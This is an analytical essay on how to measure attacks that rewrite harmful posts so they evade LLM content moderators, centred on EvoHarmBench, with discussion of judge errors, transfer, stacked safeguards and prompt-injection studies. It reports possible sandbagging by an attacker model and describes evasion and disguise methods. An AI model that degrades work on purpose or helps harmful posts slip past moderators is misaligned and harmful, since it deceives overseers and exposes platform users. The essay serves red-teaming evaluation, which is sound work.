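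This calculation assumes that the pooled validation applies to each moderator. Nearly half the sample comes from the six small models, and the judge's precision could be higher on rewrites aimed at a particular commercial moderator, but twenty rewrites per side are too few to tell. Sampling error also matters. If both percentages were at the favourable ends of their 95% intervals, the ceiling would rise from 83% to about 88%, which GLM 5.1 and all six small models still exceed. The misplaced rewrites add more doubt. The calculation is good enough to reject "lower bound" as a general description, but too rough to correct any one moderator's score.

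The main finding holds up better, because even an average success rate of 67% after rewriting would be far above the 38.4% of posts that the same seven models missed in the direct audit.

It would be a mistake to correct the benchmark's figures by rearranging the equation from Chouldechova and colleagues, which gives

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the validation sample, the judge accepted 64% of the harmful rewrites and 54% of the harmless ones. If it accepted 90% of all passing rewrites in the full results, the equation would put the harmful share at 350%. The error comes from the TPR and FPR, which Jian and colleagues distorted by selecting rewrites according to the judge's score. That selection doesn't distort the share of harmful rewrites on each side of the threshold, so the formula for *H* suits this kind of sample, unlike the rearranged equation.

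### When the attacker searches against the judge

Even occasional random mistakes by the judge can seriously distort a search, because the search keeps whatever scores well. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of rewrites that have lost their harmful meaning. If the errors are independent, an attacker who makes 13 harmless rewrites of one text has a 49% chance of getting at least one accepted. Scoring whole clusters, as EvoHarmBench does, averages out some of these errors, but the attacker can still learn from the judge's explanations what it tends to accept. Using one model as both rewriter and judge is also risky, because language models can favour their own output. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that the design may introduce evaluator bias.

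*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit by researchers in Munich and Montreal, looked at what happens to judges under attack. The researchers took 100 harmful requests and ran five attacks on four open chatbots. One attack just asked directly, several times. Another optimised its prompts using a judge's scores, and another generated up to 10,000 variations of a request and let a judge pick the best. (The paper classes a fourth, in which a language model refines the prompt, as independent of the judge, but elsewhere describes it as using a judge's feedback.)

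People then rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first must be right, since the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid others to label 4,272, and the abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* on the ICML conference's website also gives 6,642. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts are evidently correct, and about 22% of the responses were harmful, since the researchers note that there were fewer responses at each higher level of harm.

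That figure is striking because an automated judge had already flagged every one of these responses as harmful. The researchers then tried four other judges. Their main comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would score 50%, and many results were close to that. Average accuracy across all requests was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption.

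The title somewhat overstates the case. The researchers labelled only flagged responses, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so accuracy on all the chatbots' responses would be much higher. They also can't tell how much harm the first judge missed. But the flagged responses are the ones that matter for an attack success rate, because each would count as a success.

The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved the attack that picked from thousands of variations from most successful to least. Over that many tries, a judge that errs once in a thousand will almost certainly accept a harmless variation as harmful. The evidence on the other attacks is less clear. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat during the searches. If the attackers were steadily learning to fool the judges, one would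 expect the judges' scores to rise consistently, but they didn't.

Multiplying by precision is also an incomplete correction, because it removes false successes but doesn't add back the real ones that the judge missed. For EvoHarmBench, it would lower 80.3% to 67%, the bottom of the range in the table.

Using a panel of judges doesn't solve this problem, because the four judges tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. When three of them misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too. Each judge's accuracy was between 51% and 59% overall, but only between 17% and 30% on responses the other three misjudged. If their errors were independent, the two figures would be about the same.

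### A procedure for the final check

The judge inside the loop should only guide the search. A second judge, built on another developer's model, should score the final rewrites, and the attacker should never see its scores or explanations, so that it can't tune its rewrites to the scores that decide the result. Judges share many of their errors, so the second judge can't replace people. But it can sort thousands of rewrites into probably harmful and probably not, which makes a modest number of human labels more useful and gives provisional figures for clusters too small to label.

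The readers should see only the rewrite. If they know that every text is a disguised violation, they will guess, so the evaluator should mix in ordinary harmless posts from the same platform. These also show how often readers see harm that isn't there. Each reader writes one sentence describing what the post says or offers. Someone else then compares that sentence with the plain-language meaning that the experts recorded for the seed text, and with the moderator's policy. For posts in a community's private code, some readers should know the community, or the evaluator will reject rewrites that the intended audience would understand.

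Afterwards, the same readers can see the original and answer again. If they recognise the harmful meaning in many more rewrites the second time, that would mean many rewrites are recognisable only to someone who has seen the original. The evaluator should publish both recognition rates but base the success rate on the first.

For each moderator, the evaluator should draw a separate random sample of the rewrites that passed, taking some from each side of the second judge's threshold. Labeling only rewrites above the threshold would reveal false successes but no missed ones. Pooling the moderators would hide the differences that Chouldechova and colleagues warn about, which are likely here because each moderator's rewrites were adapted to its particular weaknesses. The formula for *H* then gives the success rate, with the moderator's own two percentages in place of 0.838 and 0.771.

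The side above the threshold usually needs more labels, because it contains most of the passing rewrites. With an ASR@Readable of 80%, a bypass rate of 90% and percentages like EvoHarmBench's, 200 labels above the threshold and 50 below would give a margin of about 4 points either way, compared with about 13 points for 20 labels on each side. The real margins will be somewhat wider because texts from the same cluster resemble each other, so the sample should cover as many clusters as possible. Labeling 250 texts for each of seven moderators, with three readers per text, would take 5,250 readings and cost about 12,900 yuan at the rate Jian and colleagues paid their annotators.

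To check whether the attacker exploited the loop's judge, readers can label a further sample from the first round, made up of early and final rewrites that the judge scored at 0.5 or above. If they find harm in 90% of the early rewrites but 70% of the final ones, the attacker has probably learned to satisfy the judge without preserving the harm.

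## Testing a strategy on new texts and other moderators

A success rate from the rewriting loop measures how often the attacker got the texts it practised on past the moderator it practised against. A spammer cares more about whether the same strategy will work on new adverts. An operator may want to know whether a second moderator would have caught what the first one missed.

Success on new texts and on other moderators depends on whether the attacker can reuse what it found. A strategy that gets a whole cluster of texts past a moderator exposes a weakness in how the moderator handles all of them. Searching separately for a way to get each text through may find only unrelated mistakes. Those successes can still share a cause, but testers have to try the method that worked on one text on the others to find out.

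### Four places to test a strategy

| Texts | Moderator | What a high success rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Development texts | The one attacked during development | One instruction covers these texts |
| Held-out texts from the same cluster | The same one | The instruction works on new texts of this kind |
| Texts from a different cluster | The same one | The weakness is not limited to one kind of post |
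| Any of these | A different one | The two moderators share the weakness |

Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack method as a process that takes a system, a set of prompts and a judge, and produces ways of altering prompts. The evaluator can then score these alterations with the same system, prompts and judge, or with different ones. EvoHarmBench's main results use the same three throughout, so the reported success rates come from the same texts on which the loop tests its revisions.

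The 80.3% average therefore shows that a single instruction can often disguise most of a cluster of about 22 posts, but it doesn't measure how well the instruction would work on new posts. Because the revising model receives comments on every text, it can tailor the instruction to particular phrases in those posts. At the extreme, the "strategy" would be a list of separate rewrites. Giummarra and colleagues found with other prompt optimisers that a gain on the items used for selection can vanish on new ones.

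### Holding some texts back

To test for this with a cluster of 20 adverts, for example, the evaluator picks 12 at random for development before the loop starts and sets the other 8 aside. The attacker runs all its rounds on the 12. The evaluator then applies the final strategy to the 8 once and reports the result, whatever it is. If the evaluator revises the strategy after seeing that result, the 8 become development texts too.

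Suppose the strategy succeeds on 10 of the 12 development texts (83%) and 5 of the 8 held-out texts (63%). The 95% interval for the held-out rate runs from about 31% to 86%, so the strategy could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. Even if it succeeded on all 8 held-out texts, the interval would extend down to 68%. The drop from 83% to 63% could also be due to chance. If the 15 successes were distributed at random among the 20 texts, 10 or more would fall among the development texts about 30% of the time.

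One cluster is too small, but the evaluator can pool many. With *K* clusters, *m* held-out texts in each and an overall success rate *p*, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √( [*p*(1 − *p*) / (*Km*)] · [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] ),

where ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if all the texts in a cluster succeed or fail together. Some similarity is likely, because the texts share a strategy. The table gives the margin for a success rate of 62.5% and eight held-out texts per cluster.

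| Clusters | Held-out texts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | ±11 points | ±19 points | ±30 points |
| 40 | 320 | ±5 points | ±9 points | ±15 points |
| 229 | 1,832 | ±2 points | ±4 points | ±6 points |

With all of EvoHarmBench's clusters, the pooled figure would be precise enough to show whether strategies generally carry over to new texts, but not which ones do. The margins would be somewhat wider than those in the table because many of the 229 clusters are closely related. The test takes only 1,832 more rewrites, verdicts and judgments per moderator, compared with about 65,000 for the main run.

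The evaluator should put near-duplicates on the same side of the split between development and held-out texts. Spammers post the same advert many times with small changes, and if a strategy is developed on one copy, a held-out copy isn't a new text. A cluster of five texts is too small to divide once, but the evaluator can develop a strategy several times, leaving out a different text each time. This takes several times as much work, and the result describes the attacker's method of developing strategies more than any one strategy.

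Holding texts back also weakens the attacker, which learns from 12 verdicts a round instead of 20. Jian and colleagues could have avoided this by testing on posts left over from their original collection. Those posts should include at least the most common patterns.

The next test uses a different cluster, and the evaluator should take its texts from a different base group, because two clusters from the same group may contain much the same posts. Failure on a different cluster isn't a defect in the strategy either, since there is no reason to expect, for example, a trick for hiding a seller's contact details to work on an insult.

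### What an attacker can learn from thousands of texts

*Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) tested an attacker against misinformation classifiers on held-out texts. The attacker, XARELLO, which came before the team's TREPAT system, learns from its successes and failures which edits tend to change a classifier's decision. The researchers trained it on between 1,670 and 3,200 texts per task, used 400 others to choose the best version, and ran the final test on about 400 more. They also ran XARELLO on the final texts without training it first, so the difference between the two results shows how much the training helped.

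The table gives the share of new texts on which each version changed the classifier's decision, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Task | BERT, no practice | BERT, after practice | Gemma, no practice | Gemma, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 76.9% (90) | 96.2% (30) | 89.9% (60) | 98.6% (15) |
| Fact-checking claims | 86.2% (74) | 99.5% (7) | 90.4% (66) | 99.5% (7) |
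| Rumour threads | 33.3% (764) | 43.6% (632) | 43.4% (666) | 49.2% (539) |
| News articles | 56.0% (600) | 58.3% (564) | 75.2% (428) | 75.7% (374) |

Practice helped a lot on short texts. The attacker needed about a tenth as many queries for a fact-checking claim and almost never failed. The classifiers evidently have weaknesses that recur across texts and that an attacker can learn. Practice hardly helped on news articles. The researchers attribute this to length, since a long article offers far more possible edits than the attacker could explore during practice. Length can't be the whole explanation, because practice raised success on the long rumour threads from 53.7% to 97.3% against an older type of neural network.

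Przybyła and colleagues argue that an attack needing five or so messages is more realistic than one needing over a hundred. But those five messages don't include the queries XARELLO used for practice. It could make up to 25 attempts at each text and went through the practice set 20 times. For 3,200 texts, that allows up to 1.6 million queries, each answered with a numerical score. A large organisation with its own copy of the classifier could do this, but someone posting from ordinary accounts could not.

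Success here also means only that the decision changed. The team read 67 successful rewrites of propaganda sentences and found non-words, broken grammar and, in some cases, a missing part that the sentence needed. XARELLO still tries several edits on each new text, with feedback, so it reuses experience from earlier texts rather than one fixed instruction. A held-out test of EvoHarmBench's strategies would be stricter, because each new text would get only one rewrite.

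### Trying the rewrites on another moderator

Rewrites developed against one moderator can also work on others. For EvoHarmBench, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of three moderators and submitted them to the other two without further revision. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded. In their ethics statement, the XARELLO team say that adversarial examples work only on the model they were found for, but these results contradict that as a general rule.

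They also divide each of these rates by the success rate on the original moderator, which gives 65.7% to 73.2%, and conclude that the attacks remain substantially effective. This ratio overstates the attacker's success, though, because the second moderator would have missed many of the posts anyway. The table shows the transfer results next to each target's miss rate in the direct audit.

| Rewrites developed against | Tried on | Success on the original moderator | Success on the target | Target's direct miss rate | Gain from transfer | Gain from attacking the target itself |
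|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 50.3% | 36.2% | 14 points | 37 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 55.4% | 37.1% | 18 points | 36 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 72.3% | 48.7% | 31.7% | 17 points | 41 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 52.9% | 37.1% | 16 points | 36 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 52.8% | 31.7% | 21 points | 41 points |
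| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 52.5% | 36.2% | 16 points | 37 points |

Measured this way, rewrites developed on another moderator gain 14 to 21 points, compared with 36 to 41 for rewrites developed on the target. About two fifths to half of the gain therefore carries over, which is a lot for an attacker who has never submitted anything to the target.

The comparison is rough because the direct miss rates cover all 5,002 posts, while the transfer results cover only 1,000 rewrites. GPT-5.5's sample has a success rate of 76.6%, compared with 73.1% for its full set, and a simple random sample of 1,000 would rarely differ that much. If the sampled posts were easier to get past any moderator, the gains in the table are too high. Submitting the seed texts of the same 1,000 rewrites to each target would fix this and take 1,000 calls per target.

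The transfer experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from what the attacker learned, because it has no comparison with rewrites made without feedback. Those rewrites might have helped against all three moderators too. The three moderators used the same lenient instructions, so some of their shared errors may come from the instructions rather than the models. Moderators on two platforms with different policies might share fewer errors.

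Jian and colleagues transferred finished rewrites, not strategies. The harder test is to apply a strategy developed against GPT-5.5 to held-out posts and submit the rewritten posts to Claude. No one has published results from such a test.

Transfer rates also depend heavily on the choice of denominator. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) attacked Llama Guard 2 with adversarial texts developed against four BERT-type classifiers, and counted a transfer only if Llama Guard had judged the original text correctly. On a collection of rude and offensive comments, the transfer rate was 1.8% to 3.1%. Llama Guard had recognised only about 6.5% of the original toxic comments, because its policy doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. Few of them could therefore count as transfers, so the low rate is weak evidence of robustness. On hate speech, which the policy does cover, the rate for toxic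 texts was 31% to 42%.

*Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026), which tests classifiers that decide which side of an issue a post takes, has the opposite problem. It counts every error on a transferred rewrite, including errors the classifier would have made on the original. It reports more transfer between similar models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, than to prompted language models. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* concludes that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the type of model, but it tested only one target, so it could hardly have detected an effect of the target's type.

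### Whether two moderators are better than one

An operator can run two moderators and block a text if either objects. This helps only if they miss different texts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship. If two moderators miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same texts, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + φ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ),

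where φ is the correlation between their misses. Two moderators that each miss half the texts will jointly miss 25% if their misses are unrelated (φ = 0), 40% if φ is 0.6, and 50% if they always miss the same texts.

EvoHarmBench's transfer results aren't enough to calculate φ, because Jian and colleagues report how often each moderator failed but not how often both failed on the same rewrite. Of the rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, 76.6% succeeded on GPT-5.5 and 50.3% on Claude. The share that succeeded on both could be anywhere from 26.9% to 50.3%, which corresponds to a φ between about −0.55 and +0.56. Higher values are more likely, because a rewrite that the judge finds unrecognisable counts as unsuccessful against both moderators. The researchers presumably have the individual verdicts, so they could calculate φ by counting the rewrites that succeeded on both.

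Even that count would describe an attacker who had seen only one moderator's verdicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three measurements that are easy to confuse:

- attack each safeguard separately, then compare which harmful goals the attacker achieved against each;
- give every safeguard the same attack texts and count how often they fail together;
- attack the whole stack and let the attacker respond to its combined verdict.

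Only the last of the three measurements shows what an operator will face. The researchers took all three on seven safeguards for a chatbot, including a guard model (a classifier that screens requests and responses), using 100 harmful requests and an automated search for jailbreaks. Most of the results are for Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open model.

In the separate attacks, the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations alone don't show that the safeguards share a blind spot, because some requests were easier than others regardless of the safeguard. Two independent runs of the same attack on the chatbot with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and allowing for differences in difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. Posts surely differ in the same way, since some are easy to disguise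 from any moderator. A moderation test has no undefended baseline, because without a moderator every text passes. The nearest equivalent is to attack the same moderator twice, from different random seeds, and check whether the results for two different moderators are more strongly correlated than the results of two runs against one of them.

Two safeguards' failures on the shared attack texts were perfectly correlated, but only because neither safeguard blocked any of the 800 prompts. Before measuring overlap, an evaluator should check that each moderator blocks at least some of them.

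The next table compares the attacker's success rate against the stacks with the rate predicted from the separate attacks. The predicted rate is the share of requests that had succeeded against every member of a stack when each was attacked alone.

| Stack | Predicted | Best single member | Stack attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
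| Four different pairs | 59–67% | 65–73% | 66–76% |

The six-layer stack outperformed its best member by about 7 points, rather than the predicted 17. No pair did better than its stronger member alone. The guard model accounted for nearly all of the full stack's performance.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards, but random variation between runs may explain a good part of it. The attack succeeds on about 74% of requests against the bare chatbot, and with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, only about 67% would succeed in both of two runs. The prediction for a pair would therefore be 67% even if neither safeguard did anything, and for three of the four pairs it was between 65% and 67%. Either way, combining results from separate attacks makes a stack of safeguards look better than it is.

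A safeguard can also be strong against only one kind of attacker. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the automated search, which recombined stock sentences. When a language model reworded the requests, 19% succeeded, even though it made a median of 24 attempts per request and the search made 720. The other six safeguards all did better against the language model, as expected with so few attempts. In content moderation, the attacker is likely to be a language model or a person rewording a post, so a good result against mechanical edits is little evidence that a safeguard will hold up in use.

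Stacking safeguards increases false alarms. The seven-layer stack refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, while the chatbot alone refused 8%. Only 60% of the requests were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone. The stack refused more because two of the safeguards change what the chatbot reads or how it answers, which affects the other safeguards. Moderators that independently read the same post don't interfere with each other like this. If each of two moderators blocks 5% of harmless posts, the pair will block between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

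## Separating the effect of feedback from extra attempts and attacker skill

An attacker may reach a high success rate after 12 rounds of rewriting because it learned from the moderator's verdicts, simply because it had 13 chances at each text, or because it rewrites so well that its first attempt would have worked. A low success rate is ambiguous too, because a clumsy or unwilling attacker will fail against any moderator. A few extra runs on the same texts can separate these explanations.

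### Four conditions on the same texts

The table describes four ways to run the test, with two invented sets of results. Both sets start and end close to EvoHarmBench's averages.

| Condition | What the attacker does | Success, example A | Success, example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | Submits each text as written | 38% | 38% |
| One rewrite | Applies the starting strategy once | 74% | 43% |
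| Repeated rewriting without feedback | Makes as many attempts as the full loop, but learns nothing from the results | 79% | 52% |
| Full loop | Revises after each round of verdicts and comments | 80% | 80% |

The step from no rewriting to one rewrite measures the effect of rewriting. The next step measures the effect of extra attempts, and the last measures the effect of feedback. In example A, rewriting adds 36 points, extra attempts 5 and feedback 1. In example B, the gains are 5, 9 and 28. An evaluator who ran only the first and last conditions would see the same 42-point rise in both examples. But in example A almost any rewording defeats the moderator, while in example B the operator could remove much of the danger by telling blocked users less.

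The third condition is the hardest to set up fairly. In a test with one strategy per cluster, the revising model writes twelve new strategies without seeing any verdicts, reasons or meaning scores. The program tries all 13 strategies, then uses the verdicts to choose the best by the same rule as the full loop. The revising model may see its own earlier strategies to avoid repeating them. The rewriting model, its settings, the judge and the number of moderator calls should all match the full loop.

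An attacker without feedback can still have experience. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) deals with an attacker that has a fixed library of attacks and a limited number of attempts, and it separates past success rates, guidance from the content of the request, and results from earlier requests. The attacker should start the control run with the same knowledge it has at the start of the full loop. Otherwise, the measured effect of feedback will include the effect of that knowledge.

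EvoHarmBench covers three of the four conditions. Jian and colleagues tabulate results for the direct audit and the full loop, and plot success on the initial rewrite without giving the numbers. They report no run with as many attempts as the full loop but no feedback, so their results don't show how much of the gain after the first rewrite came from feedback. Running the missing condition on 40 of the 229 clusters would take about 11,400 rewrites per moderator, and the same number each of verdicts and judgments.

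The evaluator can also run the full loop twice, once giving the attacker only verdicts and once adding the moderator's reasons. Experiments on AI agents suggest that the amount of information in the feedback matters. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) splits the attacker's work between a critic, which explains why an attack failed, and a proposer, which writes the next one. Attacks succeeded 57.3% of the time with a separate critic and 63.2% when the agent under attack diagnosed the failure itself. When that diagnosis was made without the agent's reasoning, the success rate fell by 6 to 17 points, depending on the model and the type of attack. All of these attackers received some feedback, so the figures measure the value of a better explanation, not the full value of feedback.

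### What chance can do in thirteen attempts

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 5% and *K* = 13, this is about 49%. If one success per text is enough, an attacker that learns nothing could therefore raise its success rate from 5% to 49% just by trying again.

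The formula also assumes that every text is equally easy to disguise. The next table shows how much this assumption matters. The average chance of success on a single attempt is 5% in every row.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 13 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every text | 49% | 92% |
| 10% for half the texts, zero for the rest | 37% | 50% |
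| 100% for one text in 20, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% |

For a given average, differences between texts can only reduce the share that eventually gets through. An evaluator who knows only the average can therefore use the formula as an upper limit, but has to run a test to measure the actual effect of repetition.

In a study of agents that operate a computer, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, allowed their adaptive attacker up to ten attempts on each of 50 cases. It succeeded on 24% of them against Claude Opus 4.8, while a fixed, hand-written injection succeeded on 4%. Tests of fixed injections normally run each case once. If every case had a 4% chance per attempt, repeating the fixed injection ten times would succeed on about 34% of cases, more than the adaptive attacker's 24%. If two cases always succeeded and the other 48 never did, repetition would add nothing. The two success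 rates aren't enough to tell which scenario is closer to the truth.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the attacker learned from feedback. On 50 new cases, the attacker worked without its failure-analysis step, using either its original list of techniques or a longer list that included lessons from earlier failures. The longer list raised the success rate by 8 to 20 percentage points.

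The formula doesn't apply directly to EvoHarmBench, because a text that got through in round 3 doesn't count if the cluster's final strategy fails on it. In a cluster of 20 texts where every rewrite has an independent 5% chance of success, about 49% of the texts would get through at least once in 13 rounds. But in the best single round, only about 14% would get through on average, or just under three texts. Luck alone therefore helps a shared strategy much less than a separate search for each text. Trying 13 truly different strategies could still help a good deal, since one of them may suit the cluster. Only the run without feedback can measure that gain.

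### Repetition as a baseline

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published comparisons of jailbreaks often ignore the number of attempts. In one comparison, a method that varied the chatbot's settings had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established method. The first method generated 392 responses to each harmful prompt and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the established method got a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

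They then measured how often repetition alone succeeds. They took 160 prompts from a large study of jailbreaks and gave each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of the 50 responses counted as a success. The study had reported 31% for a single response to each unmodified prompt, and 88% for the best of its 17 specialised attacks on the same model. Most of the other attacks scored below 60%.

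The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the small gap between them means little. The 83% is also no guide to the safety of current chatbots, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and some of the prompts were not harmful. The result does show that an elaborate attack with 50 attempts needs to be compared with 50 attempts at a simple one. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that every new attack scored on its best attempt be required to beat this baseline. They suggest randomly changing each prompt as a stronger baseline than just repeating it.

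If a moderator always gives the same text the same verdict, resubmitting that text is a weak baseline. The variation has to come from rewriting, so the equivalent of random changes is to rewrite the text repeatedly without feedback. Some moderators change their verdicts on the same text. If resubmitting an unchanged post sometimes works, users will find out, so the evaluator should report how often it does.

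### Changing the attacker model

The attacker's skill affects every condition except the first. Jian and colleagues tested this by replacing DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model that normally runs their attacks, with two other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the moderator throughout. The table gives ASR@Readable.

| Category | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 94.3% | 51.3% | 14.4% |
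| Traffic diversion | 81.6% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| Spam | 72.4% | 53.8% | 27.1% |
| Gambling and fraud | 71.2% | 35.3% | 7.1% |
| Abuse | 48.3% | 24.0% | 1.2% |
| All posts | 73.0% | 39.9% | 12.3% |

Replacing DeepSeek with Qwen as the attacker lowered the result by 33 points, about twice the 16-point gap between the best and worst of the seven leading moderators under the usual attacker. Moderators can therefore be compared fairly only if they all faced the same attacker.

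Attacker skill may not account for the whole 33 points, because the replacement model was also used as the judge. Qwen may have produced worse rewrites or scored them more strictly. Having one independent judge score all three sets of final rewrites would remove this uncertainty from the final figures, although each attacker's search would still have relied on its own scores.

GPT-5.5's 12.3% success rate is very little evidence of how well Gemini moderates. GPT-5.5 refused the request, produced a harmless rewrite or returned a warning in 79.5% of cases, so it could not have scored above 20.5% even against a moderator that passed everything. In another 8.2% of cases, Gemini blocked the rewrite or the original meaning was lost. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 60% of the cases where it didn't refuse, write something harmless or return a warning, but those may have been the milder posts, so this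 isn't a fair estimate of its skill either.

In the direct audit, where nobody rewrote the posts, Gemini missed 37.1% of the same posts, so GPT-5.5 did far worse than an attacker that left every post alone. Qwen's 39.9% was barely better than the direct audit. Real users can keep a wording that works, and a test could let the attacker do the same by submitting the original first and rewriting only the posts that the moderator blocks, so that no attacker would score below the direct audit.

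Jian and colleagues say they chose DeepSeek partly because it completes "most" of the steps despite its caution. They don't report how often it refused, so refusals may have lowered the main results too, though probably by much less.

Counting refusals won't identify every unwilling attacker. Kang and colleagues also had the agent under attack write the next attack against itself. The success rate fell from 63.2% to 46.2%, while the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. But one version of the agent, based on GPT-5.1, refused on only 3.6% of tasks and still wrote weaker attacks, with its success rate on direct requests falling from 85.5% to 60.6%.

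Kang and colleagues describe this as consistent with sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, but they do not claim to have shown intent. The separate attacker can also keep a record of earlier attempts and work from instructions designed for the search, so the two proposers may have differed in more than willingness. The cause matters less to an evaluator than the effect, because a model can return a fluent rewrite every time and still be a poor attacker.

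### Comparing people with programs

Human attackers can be used to check how strong an automated attacker is. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 scenarios from their prompt-injection tests, each pairing a model with a defence. Their automated search succeeded on 69% of the scenarios, using up to 800 queries per scenario. Participants in their public contest collectively succeeded on all 29.

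The 100% counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, so the formula for repeated attempts applies with people in place of attempts. If 200 people each had an independent 2% chance of breaking a defence, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. Pooling also distorts the comparison of query counts. The researchers report that people needed fewer queries than the search, with the best participant using as few as 50. But 200 people making 50 queries each would make 10,000 in total. The search was run once per scenario, without restarts, although its results varied a lot from run to run.

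Individual participants' results were much closer to the search's. Three participants attempted every scenario, and the best of them succeeded on 75%, or about 22 scenarios, compared with 20 for the search. The other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and add that people put more effort into some scenarios than others. The comparison shows that the search missed weaknesses that at least one person could find, but not that a typical person is a better attacker than the search.

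Success per submission is even harder to interpret. In one scenario targeting Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of the contest's submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with the Spotlighting defence. The defence is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest awarded more points for shorter attacks, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting, and different people may have worked on the two versions.

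In a moderation test, each person should get the same texts and the same number of attempts as the program. The evaluator can then report separate results for the median participant, the best participant and all participants pooled. For the pooled comparison, the program should have as many independent runs as there are people.

### Whether the attacks are varied enough

An attacker can make thousands of attempts that are all versions of one idea. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, using Perspective as the target. They left out one kind of toxic comment, such as attacks on a person's identity, and gave each attack method 25 starting comments of other kinds. They measured how many of the new comments evaded Perspective, how many belonged to the missing kind, and how many did both. The table shows the results for four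 methods when identity attacks were left out.

| Method | Evaded Perspective | New kind of toxicity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 48.2% | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| Rewriting after the model explains the toxicity | 57.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Choosing another kind of toxicity, then rewriting | 21.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% |

The method that evaded Perspective most often produced the least variety. Across all five kinds of toxicity that Lal and colleagues tested, no method in their main comparison both evaded Perspective and added variety more than 6% of the time. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Perspective and the attacker, Google's PaLM 2, belong to an earlier generation. The evasion rates may also be too high, since the researchers counted every comment that got past Perspective without separately checking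 that it was still toxic.

They were looking for new kinds of harm, while an attacker who rewrites a text wants to keep the harm the same, so a rewriting test needs variety in the type of disguise. An evaluator can label every strategy, including the rejected ones, by general type, such as altered spelling, coded vocabulary or indirect phrasing. If 11 of 13 strategies alter the spelling, a low success rate is evidence mainly about altered spelling. Separate runs that each stay within one type would cover the types that were rarely tried. Jian and colleagues list several types of disguise from their example rewrites, but they don't count how often the attacker tried each one or how often it worked.

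### When a low success rate is evidence of robustness

Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can never prove a defence robust. The most it can do is try hard to break the defence and fail. Before reporting a low success rate as good news about the moderator, an evaluator should be able to show the following:

- **The same attacker succeeds elsewhere.** It should do well on the same texts, with the same budget, against a moderator with known weaknesses. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini protected by PromptGuard. That might look like partial protection, but the rate was also 75% with no defence at all.
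- **The attacker beats the simple baselines where it can.** Against the weaker moderator, the full loop should do better than both the direct audit and repeated rewriting without feedback. If it doesn't, the attacker isn't making use of what it learns.
- **The attacker was willing.** The evaluator should publish the share of requests that produced a usable harmful rewrite, because the success rate can't exceed it. If that share is 20%, a success rate of 12% is no reassurance.
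- **A stronger attack changes little.** The evaluator should try a second attacker model from another developer, fresh starts and a larger budget, at least on a sample of clusters.
- **The attempts were varied.** No general type of disguise that the platform's users are known to employ should be missing.
- **Skilled people also failed.** They should know the language and the community, and the report should give their number and how many attempts each of them made.

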